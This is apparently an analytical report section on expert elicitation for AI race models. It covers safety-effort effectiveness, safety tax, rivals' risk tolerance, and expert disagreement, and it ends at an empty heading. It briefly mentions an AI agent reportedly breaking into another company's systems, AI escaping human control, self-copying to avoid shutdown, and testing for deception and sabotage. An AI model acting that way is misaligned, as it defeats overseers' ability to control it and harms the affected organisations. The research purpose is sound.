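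Some decisions require only a lower bound on how much safety effort reduces risk. Gan considers a regulator that promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1.6 percent a month per company and to delay no stage of AI development by more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule if a month of safety research at the usual rate removes less than about 4.8 percent of later hazard. If it removes at least 5.8 percent, the regulator can keep both by having the company spend the first year entirely on safety. A regulator relying on an expert whose lower bound is 6 percent can therefore conclude that it can keep both promises, however high the expert's upper bound is.

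Gan uses a figure of 8.3 percent a month but stresses that nobody has measured it. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's judgements that the risk is 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent if outside assessors cap what each company may do. Gan assumed that the second case was equivalent to a 12-month pause with safety research at its usual rate. Two points are enough to calculate k but not to test whether the curve has the right shape.

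### What 272 experts expected from mitigation

Saeri and colleagues questioned the largest panel to estimate risks with and without extra safety measures. They ran the three rounds of their Delphi study in September, October and November 2025 and published it in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. Most of those who named an employer worked at universities or other research organisations, and nine worked at frontier AI companies.

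For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks.

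The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for the four risks with the largest reported falls. The last column treats the whole set of mitigations as one unit of effort.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.6 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 0.6 |
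| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 0.9 |

None of the 24 risks fell below 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues point out that high risks may have fallen the most simply because they had further to fall. That can't fully explain the drop for competition, which started lowest of these four but fell by the largest proportion.

These values of k are hard to use in a race model because nobody defined the unit of safety effort. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the second scenario vague because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor the answers. They acknowledge that the experts may have imagined different policies, and they state that they did not ask how well particular mitigations would work. Their data are public, so a modeller could at least check how much the implied k varies across the panel.

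A larger problem is that the mitigations are society-wide, so the study can't be used to separate the effect of one developer's effort from the effect of everyone's. Suppose two companies each contribute 10 percentage points to a 20 percent risk. If both halve their contributions, the risk falls to 10 percent. If only one does, it falls to 15 percent, and it may fall less if the careful company's delay lets its rival release a dangerous system first.

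Business as usual also includes some safety effort, since companies already run tests, and a company in a race might cut those. To account for such cuts, the modeller has to extend the curve to negative values of s, where the experts gave no answers. With p₀ at 20 percent and k at 0.69, removing one unit of today's effort would double the risk to 40 percent.

### Naming the safeguard

Researchers who study biological weapons have asked more specific questions, partly because they have little other evidence. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that biosecurity experts, unlike cybersecurity experts, have no database of past attacks going back decades and must reason about attacks that have not happened.

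In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, or 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The latter estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules) and the law required makers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

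On these medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds, and k for the whole package is 1.1. This is a better model for a race elicitation than the Delphi study's scenarios, because the experts knew which measures to imagine and the AI's abilities stayed the same. However, an AI developer controls only the protection against jailbreaking, and lawmakers would have to impose the screening. A race modeller needs estimates of the risk with neither safeguard, with each one alone and with both, since screening might account for most of the reduction or might make the developer's protections less important.

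Trials can help experts with such estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about Active Site's randomised trial of how much language models improve people's laboratory skills. In the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasts of an outbreak moved closer together once the forecasters had seen the results and each other's answers. The forecasters also thought an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that removed a fivefold improvement might only halve the risk, so modellers shouldn't treat a safeguard's success in a laboratory test as its effect on the risk of catastrophe.

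### Does safety work slow a developer down?

Even if everyone agreed on k, a modeller would still need to know how much each unit of safety effort slows development. In RAND's model, that slowdown affects x, the chance that a cautious country beats a rival that accelerates. If caution doesn't slow development, x is 0.5 and the prisoner's dilemma disappears, however large the prize. If safety work speeds up development, x is above 0.5 and caution is the better choice whatever the rival does.

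The usual view is that safety work holds back AI development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes it as a burden in computing power and time, and argues that American and Chinese developers are minimising it, citing AI labs that have shut down safety teams. An experiment described in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual view some support. Researchers trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and better safety came with a larger loss of general ability. Later methods reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

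These experiments measure how much ability an AI model loses, but a race model has to be given the time a developer loses. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a safety method that lowers a model's score by one point sets its developer back by less than a month. Months of testing before release could delay the developer far longer without lowering the score at all.

Other researchers think the tax can be very small. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's ordinary training improved its alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a trade-off between them. But *Alignment Pretraining* notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. The methods already in use may therefore be those with the lowest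 tax, and the next unit of effort could carry a higher one.

A company can also do more safety research without slowing its capability research by taking computing power from its customers. Gan (2026) models this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In the model, every new capability arrives on schedule, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. In both cases, the cumulative hazard falls by nearly half. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the period. In a real race, the company would also lose revenue that it might need for chips, so it could still fall behind later.

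The most optimistic view is that safety work helps a developer compete, because customers want reliable systems. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools, such as Petri, an AI agent that tests other models for deception, sabotage and similar behaviour. Misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025 even as models became more capable, although Rinehart treats xAI as an exception. This shows that companies can improve safety and capability in the same year, but not whether the safety work sped up or delayed releases. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not hold for much more capable systems.

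Safety work may lose some of its benefit if it speeds up development, because the developer then reaches dangerous levels of capability sooner and has less time at each level to learn how to control its systems. Organisers should therefore ask experts about the effect on speed separately from the effect on risk.

A company could test these views by running matched pairs of projects, where both projects in a pair start from the same model and have the same total staff and computing power. It would randomly choose one project in each pair to spend a larger share of those resources on safety. An outside group would record when each system met a release standard fixed in advance, how capable it was on that date, and how it performed on safety tests the developers had never seen. If the safer systems were consistently ready later, the company could state the tax in months. If they were ready at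 the same time, the tax would be negligible, and if they were ready earlier, the result would directly support Rinehart's view.

The result would probably depend on the release standard. Safety work may bring the release forward if customers refuse to buy unreliable systems, but it may only delay the release if they will buy them anyway. The company should record the release dates under both a lenient and a strict standard. Until someone runs such a test, organisers can ask experts how many months one unit of safety effort would add to the time before release, and should allow negative answers.

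## How much risk would a rival accept?

Experts on safety effort can estimate how dangerous it is to skip tests. Whether a rival would skip them anyway depends on its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk of catastrophe it would accept to win. Organisers can ask experts to estimate this directly, or work it out from what the rival thinks winning, losing and a catastrophe are worth.

### Working out a limit from three values

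Let W be the value of winning, L the value of losing safely and K the value of a catastrophe, all as the rival sees them. Suppose racing wins for certain unless it causes a catastrophe, which it does with probability p. Racing is then worth (1 − p)W + pK on average, and holding back is worth L. The two are equal when

p = (W − L)/(W − K),

so this is the rival's risk tolerance. The numerator is the first-mover premium, and the denominator is the gap between victory and ruin.

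With W = 100 and L = 40, the limit is 60/600, or 10 percent, if K is −500, and 60/150, or 40 percent, if K is −50. The table gives the limit for other values, with W fixed at 100.

| Value of losing safely | K = −50 | K = −500 | K = −5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 67% | 17% | 2.0% |
| L = 40 | 40% | 10% | 1.2% |
| L = 80 | 13% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

Tolerance rises with the premium, so a modeller who draws the two independently can get combinations that make no sense. If W is 100 and L is 80, for example, a tolerance of 40 percent requires K to be 50, so a catastrophe would leave the rival with half the value of victory.

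The formula also helps when an expert's answers conflict. Experts can place W and L on a common scale with a reference gamble, and a similar question can place K. If W is 100, L is 40 and K is −50, the formula gives a limit of 40 percent. If the expert puts the government's limit at 5 percent, either K would have to be −1,100 or L would have to be 92.5 to reconcile the answers. The facilitator can ask which the expert finds easier to believe. If the expert believes neither, they may think the government follows a rule that the formula can't represent, such as never risking millions of deaths.

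The calculation so far assumes that losing is safe. If the rival thinks the other side's victory would carry a probability q of catastrophe, the risk it will tolerate rises from t to t + q(1 − t). A limit of 10 percent becomes 19 percent if q is 10 percent, and 37 percent if q is 30 percent. Two governments that distrust each other's safety work will therefore both accept more risk, even if neither changes its mind about the value of winning. Doubt about winning lowers the limit, which falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent if racing gives only an even chance of winning and otherwise ends in a safe loss.

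### What American practitioners would accept

The most direct evidence on such limits comes from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, who surveyed American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause on large AI systems in 2023, supported the work. The organisers sent 350 invitations through professional networks, asked participants to suggest others, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. Of the 111, 87 percent were working or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service.

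Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a convenience sample that probably over-represents people interested in AI risk. Respondents also answered on their own and did not revise their answers after discussion.

The published report only paraphrases the tolerance question, and its paraphrases differ. In the main text, the question is how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI. A chart caption instead describes the probability at which pursuing AI leadership would be unacceptable. The wording matters because the highest acceptable risk and the lowest unacceptable one could fall in different answer ranges. The table follows the main text, and its second row is 100 minus the sum of the published shares.

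| Highest acceptable probability of catastrophe | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Below 1% | 35% |
| 1% to under 5% | about 15% |
| 5% to under 20% | 14% |
| 20% or higher | 12% |
| Too uncertain to say | 24% |

Under the formula, a limit of 1 percent means that falling from second place into catastrophe is 99 times as bad as falling from first place to second. At a limit of 20 percent, it is four times as bad. Some of this disagreement may be about how much leadership is worth and some about how bad a catastrophe would be, but the survey can't separate the two.

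Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and 26 percent put it at 10 percent or higher. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both this question and the one about risk tolerance. Of these, 45 percent put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16 percent in the same range and 39 percent in a lower one. The report combines the first two groups and concludes that 61 percent put the risk at or above their limit.

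That figure is probably a little too high. Someone who put the risk at 2 percent and their limit at 4 percent would have chosen the same range for both, even though their estimate was below their limit. The true share is therefore between 45 and 61 percent of the 56, who make up only half the sample.

These people's answers also don't imply that most of them want their country to stop racing. They estimated the total risk from AI, whoever leads, but a race model needs the extra risk from trying to win. If a respondent thinks the risk is 10 percent whether or not the United States leads, that may exceed their own limit, but they would see no safety benefit in giving up the lead. When asked about the balance between speed and safety, 32 percent of respondents leaned towards safety, 29 percent towards speed, and 38 percent chose a balanced approach.

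The survey's most alarming estimate is for a different event, AI operating outside human control within ten years. The median respondent gave this a probability of 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. This forecast does not measure how much danger the respondents would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), wrongly presents the 33 percent as the share of respondents who expected such a loss of control. In Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as very confident that it will happen, although at least half of them gave it a probability of 33 percent or less.

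The survey closed just before news broke that an OpenAI agent had got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili is sure that such incidents would have influenced the results. They would probably have raised respondents' estimates of the risk, but it is less obvious that they would have changed the limits. The institute could find out by asking the same people both questions again.

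### Why a rival's limit is harder to judge

Even a perfect survey of American practitioners would not reveal how much risk the American government would accept. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An analyst in Beijing might expect the United States to be cautious after reading the survey, but would expect the opposite after reading the strategy. American analysts have the same difficulty judging China, and they have less material to work from.

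One common error is mirror-imaging, or assuming that a rival wants what you want. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Chinese AI strategy puts long-term development goals first, whereas Silicon Valley pursues superintelligence. If that is right, an American who assumes that Beijing values second place at 40, when the true figure is 80, will overestimate its tolerance for risk threefold (10 percent instead of 3.3 percent, with K at −500). The error could also make the race worse, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate has more reason to accelerate itself.

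Behaviour that looks reckless may also have an innocent explanation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate Robert Jervis's work on misperception with an arms build-up, which looks aggressive to a government that expects aggression but defensive to one that thinks its neighbour feels insecure. Similarly, a country that builds AI quickly may be willing to accept a lot of risk, or it may believe the risk is small.

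Governments also have reasons to mislead. A leader gains from seeming willing to risk everything if the aim is to make a rival give up the race, and from seeming careful if the aim is to make the rival slow down. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements of concern, including a warning that AI could in the long term replace humankind and cause its extinction. MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, has a motive to find such statements encouraging. The statements are evidence that the subject is acceptable in Chinese public debate, but a warning like this one contains no probability that a modeller could use.

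Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that international events helped make AI safety a possible policy priority in China, though one that ranks below faster economic growth. It describes the experts behind CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, as apparently sincere in their concern about catastrophic risks. Sincere advisers can raise a government's estimate of the danger, but the government still decides how much to accept.

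Respondents may interpret the word "risk" differently. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), which compiles public statements from both countries, finds that their experts share an understanding of some safety problems. But Chinese discussions of AI safety also cover content that could incite people to overthrow the socialist system. A Chinese official might count a threat to Communist Party rule as an "AI catastrophe" unless the question specifies the harm.

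### What surveys in China show

No published survey or elicitation appears to have asked Chinese experts for the highest probability of catastrophe they would accept, or think their government would accept. Two surveys come fairly close.

Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, report on a 2021 questionnaire of 1,032 people in China. The respondents included AI researchers, other scientists and people in unrelated jobs. "Strong AI" meant AI that at least matches human intelligence in every respect. Sixty-eight percent said it would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77 percent said people should develop it. Among 63 respondents with honours from Chinese scientific bodies, the figures were 72 and 79 percent.

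If nearly everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of respondents must have given both answers. These people evidently accept some risk, but they were not asked how much. An existential risk could mean a 30 percent chance of extinction to one person and a 0.1 percent chance to another. Respondents also were not asked to consider whether another country would develop strong AI if China held back.

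In *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, many of whose graduates become influential. Forty-three percent opposed a worldwide six-month pause on large AI systems and 35 percent supported one. In a poll of Americans, 19 to 23 percent opposed a pause and 58 to 61 percent supported one, depending on the wording.

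The Chinese students see less risk from AI, so their answers don't show that they tolerate more of it. Only 17 percent thought that AI could threaten the human race, and 80 percent thought it would do more good than harm. A student who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 percent and would accept at most 1 percent has good reason to oppose a pause. Answers to policy questions depend on both how much risk people expect and how much they would accept, so organisers who want to measure the second have to specify the probability in the question.

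Corvino and Li also warn that people under an authoritarian government may give safe answers out of fear. Their survey was anonymous, but students had to submit their WeChat IDs to get paid. The students' support for government regulation and for cooperation with the United States matched official preferences, which makes those answers hard to interpret.

Chinese experts can take part in international studies. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the Delphi study with 272 experts, lists Tsinghua researchers among the participants. They estimated how likely various harms were, and participants in a similar later round could also give limits on acceptable risk.

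### What behaviour can reveal

A government that goes ahead with a dangerous project shows that it would accept at least the risk it perceived, but not how much more it would have accepted. The foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology's survey describes how the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate, in 1942, the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The decision to proceed puts a lower bound on the acceptable risk, but the value of that bound is unknown without a record of the estimate.

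Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played the part of companies in two-player races. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who got furthest won a prize of 100. A player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of unsafe moves, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

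The data supported neither of the two predictions that the experimenters had planned in advance to test. If players had fixed limits on risk that varied from person to person, raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent should have made some of them switch to safe moves, and those who chose riskier gambles in a separate test should have made more unsafe moves.

A better predictor was what the opponent had just done. For a player who was level and had just made a safe move, the odds of an unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent's last move had been unsafe. This doesn't mean that players' values kept changing. We can apply the formula for risk tolerance to the game, with K at zero because a setback wipes out a player's earnings. Over nine rounds, take a player who cares only about average earnings and compares two plans, all safe moves or all unsafe moves:

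- Against an opponent who always plays safe, unsafe play wins 121.6 and safe play ties for 59. The player should accept a setback risk of up to 51 percent.
- Against an opponent who always plays unsafe, unsafe play ties for 68 and safe play loses with 5.4. The player should accept up to 92 percent.

The same person can therefore have a risk tolerance of 51 or 92 percent, depending on the opponent. An expert who gives a single tolerance for a rival has to assume something about what everyone else is doing.

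The evidence for the fear of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, those who were further ahead were less likely to switch to an unsafe one. That result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move against a safe one, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another unsafe move. The experimenters found the effects of race position and of the opponent's last move in exploratory analyses, after their planned tests had failed, and they warn against reading either as causal. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when they endanger everyone.

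In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams representing the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies compete to develop very advanced AI, and shared catastrophe is possible. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The three facilitators who had run the games each listed the patterns they had noticed, then grouped the lists together in a session led by a colleague who had run none of them.

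The facilitators almost always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, they often defected. The final outcome usually depended on a dice roll that determined whether the AI was safe.

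This suggests that even people who know about AI risk may accept a lot of it near the end of a race. At least 39 of the 43 games included some participants with expert knowledge. But players face no real catastrophe if they lose the dice roll, and they may prefer an exciting ending to a postponed one. The facilitators also helped design the game, decided the outcomes of many of its events, and co-wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

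The game is weaker still as evidence about China. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that China usually acted more predictably than the United States to reduce catastrophic risk, but that may reflect how Western players imagine Beijing. They also noticed that even American players struggled to switch quickly between playing a president from one US party and a president from the other, and portraying the Chinese leadership accurately is presumably harder.

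Such games would be more useful for estimating risk tolerance if the facilitator announced the probability of disaster before each deployment, varied it from 1 to 50 percent between games, and recorded whether the team went ahead. The results would at least show the highest risk players accept in the game, and whether they accept more when another team is close behind.

Even a decision with real consequences, such as OpenAI's training pause of September 2026, can reveal very little about how much risk a company would accept. Suppose a pause lowers a company's payoff by 1 unit on the scale where winning is worth 100. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1/(W − K), which is 0.17 percentage points if K is −500 and 0.67 points if K is −50. A company with a limit of 10 percent and one with a limit of 40 percent would therefore both pause to remove one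 percentage point of risk. We would learn more about a company's limit if it refused such a pause despite believing that it would remove several points of risk.

### Asking about a rival

A direct question should fix the probability, the alternative and the people who decide:

> In 2030, China's leaders learn that within a year a US company will have an AI system that can do all AI research. A Chinese company can get there first if it skips safety tests. The leaders' own advisers say that the US system is safe, and that skipping the tests carries a probability p of an accident that kills more than 10 million people. What is the highest p at which the leaders would let the company skip the tests? Give the lowest plausible value, the highest, your best guess, and your confidence that the true value lies between your two bounds.

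Organisers can then repeat the question, with the advisers now saying the US system carries a 10 percent chance of the same accident. An expert whose first answer was 10 percent should now give about 19 percent if the leaders weigh outcomes as the formula assumes. An unchanged answer would suggest the expert thinks the leaders have a fixed limit, whatever the rival does.

To detect mirror-imaging, organisers could ask a panel in the United States and a panel in China the same questions about both governments. Each panel would also predict the other's median answers. Organisers could check these predictions, which is rarely possible for questions about risk tolerance. They could start with published surveys, for instance by asking American experts what share of the Tsinghua and Peking students opposed a six-month pause. Experts who say about 20 percent, the share opposed in the American poll,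 may be projecting their own country's views. However, someone who predicts students' answers well may still misjudge the Chinese leadership.

Some race models need only a rough answer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, enmity is the same thing as risk tolerance. When no team knows anyone's capability and μ is 1, two teams take full precautions at any tolerance up to 50 percent, so an estimated range of 1 to 40 percent is narrow enough. With five teams, the threshold is 20 percent, and at a tolerance of 40 percent the probability of disaster is 50 percent. The organisers could then ask only how likely it is that the rival's tolerance is above 20 percent.

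## Why do industry, government and forecasting experts disagree, and how should their answers be combined?

A panel for an AI race model can include AI company staff, current or former officials, and trained forecasters. On some questions about AI, specialists and forecasters have given answers that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Averaging such answers may produce a number that depends mostly on who agreed to join the panel.

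### What each group knows

Company staff work with AI systems that nobody outside has used, so they find out early how much those systems speed up research. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents were working six hours there for every hour an employee worked. Staff may also have a financial stake in their answers. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company, and employees who own shares gain if investors think winning the AI race would be enormously valuable. It is harder to guess how working there affects their estimates of danger. Nolan writes that Anthropic built itself around the fear that AI could end humanity, so it may have attracted people who already thought the risk was high.

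Officials know how their own government makes decisions, and some have seen intelligence on rivals. They are better placed than an engineer to judge a foreign leader's risk tolerance, but they may have an outdated idea of what AI can do. Some are new to giving numerical probabilities. IAPS recruited policy experts with experience in places such as the Defense Department and the CIA for its workshop on government-led AI projects, and opened with a forecasting lesson designed mainly for them.

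Trained forecasters have a record of accurate predictions, which the other groups usually lack. IAPS notes that superforecasters have beaten subject experts on questions that resolve within a year. The evidence for longer periods is thin and comes from quantities that change slowly, whereas most people expect the quantities in an AI race to change faster. Forecasters may also have to learn much of the subject from the briefing.

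### How far apart the answers are

In the IAPS workshop, the six forecasters gave an average probability of 28 percent that a US government-led project would be first to build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. The five policy experts gave 40 percent. The policy experts also thought it more likely that the military or an intelligence agency would control such a project (53 percent, compared with the forecasters' 40 percent). They may know better what the government can do, or they may overrate an institution they know well. With only 11 people, the gap could also be due to chance, and it is small compared with the average 90 percent range of 11 to 61 percent.

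METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, found larger gaps in a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029, so that two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. For each of four extreme events, such as a doubling of the world's energy use in a single year, the experts' median was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent.

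Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive seem to differ by decades, but much of that comes from the choice of milestone:

| Who answered | What they expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| National security practitioners | AGI-like systems | Around 2032 |
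| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |

Only the first two rows answer the same question. Both come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), whose panellists answered in April and May. To count, the AI also had to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists gave the year in which most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that it will happen before then. Someone who gave the median expert's answer to every part of the question would therefore put the date with an even chance after 2050 but before 2065.

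The practitioners are the 111 people surveyed by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. An "AGI-like" system need not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's strict test. Kokotajlo's date, from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concerns only software engineering. Kokotajlo had moved it earlier, from late 2029, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again. A company could reach Kokotajlo's milestone in 2028 and still be years from AI that outperforms lawyers and managers, so Kokotajlo and the median expert could both be right. The average of the four dates is 2039, but it isn't a forecast because the dates don't all refer to the same milestone.

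Forecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years earlier than the median expert.

### What drives the gaps?

People who read the same question may picture different events. METR reports that its experts generally thought a tripling of AI progress would imply AGI, while the superforecasters disagreed about whether it would. When participants were then asked how likely extreme events would be after such a tripling, many were imagining different scenarios.

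Asking for forecasts under a well-chosen condition can show what people disagree about. METR's participants also estimated the chance of a tripling if AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent, but the superforecasters' rose from 8 to 18 percent. Most of the disagreement about acceleration therefore seems to be about whether AI will become that good at research, which observers will eventually be able to check. The disagreement about extreme events remained even when participants assumed that progress sped up tenfold.

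The time horizon can matter just as much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, worked together for eight weeks in 2023. At the end, the median probability they gave to an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent in the concerned group and 0.12 percent among the sceptics. When the question covered the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a major fall in population, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. Both groups thought AI was about 90 percent likely to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

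Some groups disagree because they have had different experiences. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. Among staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of adults. Fifty-nine percent of staff said AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26 percent of adults who use AI at work. Yet the two groups saw nearly the same link between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment.

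The Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) describes a study that put the answers of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, person by person, into one economic model. The median growth rate of the US economy in 2030 was 17.1 percent on the staff's answers and 5.4 percent on the public's. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Two groups could likewise agree on how an AI race works but get different results from a race model because they supply different inputs. The staff may know better what AI can do at its best, while the public may know better how much it helps in an ordinary job, so the organisers have to say which of these they are asking about.

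It is hard to tell whether experts disagree because they have different information or because their existing views affected which field they entered. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them. The way researchers select participants also affects the size of the gaps they measure. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through the effective altruism community and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, so their medians don't show how divided experts are in general.

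Experts also disagree about base rates (how often similar things have happened before). IAPS gave its participants a list of 35 American innovations. The government had led 23 percent of the notable AI developments on the list, 40 percent of the general-purpose technologies and 78 percent of the megaprojects. Someone who thinks AI is mainly a megaproject should start from a much higher probability than someone who thinks the history of AI is the best guide. When IAPS weighted its five categories equally, it got 59 percent, with a 90 percent range of 21 to 88 percent.

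The sceptics and the concerned group also started from different precedents. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. More data on current AI systems can't settle which precedent applies.

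Differences in moral values seem to matter less, at least for forecasts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments made on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces disputes about AI risk mainly to different causal models, forecasts and ideas about intelligence. It covers only the reasons speakers gave in public. Values probably matter more for some race inputs, because experts who agree on the consequences of winning may still value them differently.

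### How far does discussion move people?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project, the median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, forecasting and debating, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Even so, the concerned group's median forecast fell only from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said the changes in their forecasts had nothing to do with the debate.

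Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One strong crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the institute expects one of the best cruxes to close only about 5 percent of the gap.

Participants' answers also changed little during the three-hour IAPS workshop. Eight of the 11 participants raised their main estimate because of the data on past innovations, but most changes were small. IAPS emphasises that the first estimates explained 90 percent of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9). That doesn't by itself show that the estimates barely moved, since the figure would be 100 percent if everyone had moved up by ten points. The average width of the participants' ranges barely changed, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

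Opponents in other fields don't often change each other's minds either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had worked with an opponent said beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that two perfectly rational people who share the same starting assumptions cannot disagree once each one's conclusion and rationality are common knowledge between them. Experts who still disagree after a long exchange must therefore have started from different assumptions, doubt each other's reasoning or honesty, or fall short of perfect rationality. The modeller cannot assume in any of these cases that the two groups' errors are random and will cancel out.

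Events may change forecasters' minds more than debate does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel twice, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale (electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9). Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which halved the gap between the two groups. Organisers could therefore ask a panel the same questions every year to see which differences persist.

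### Five ways to combine two answers

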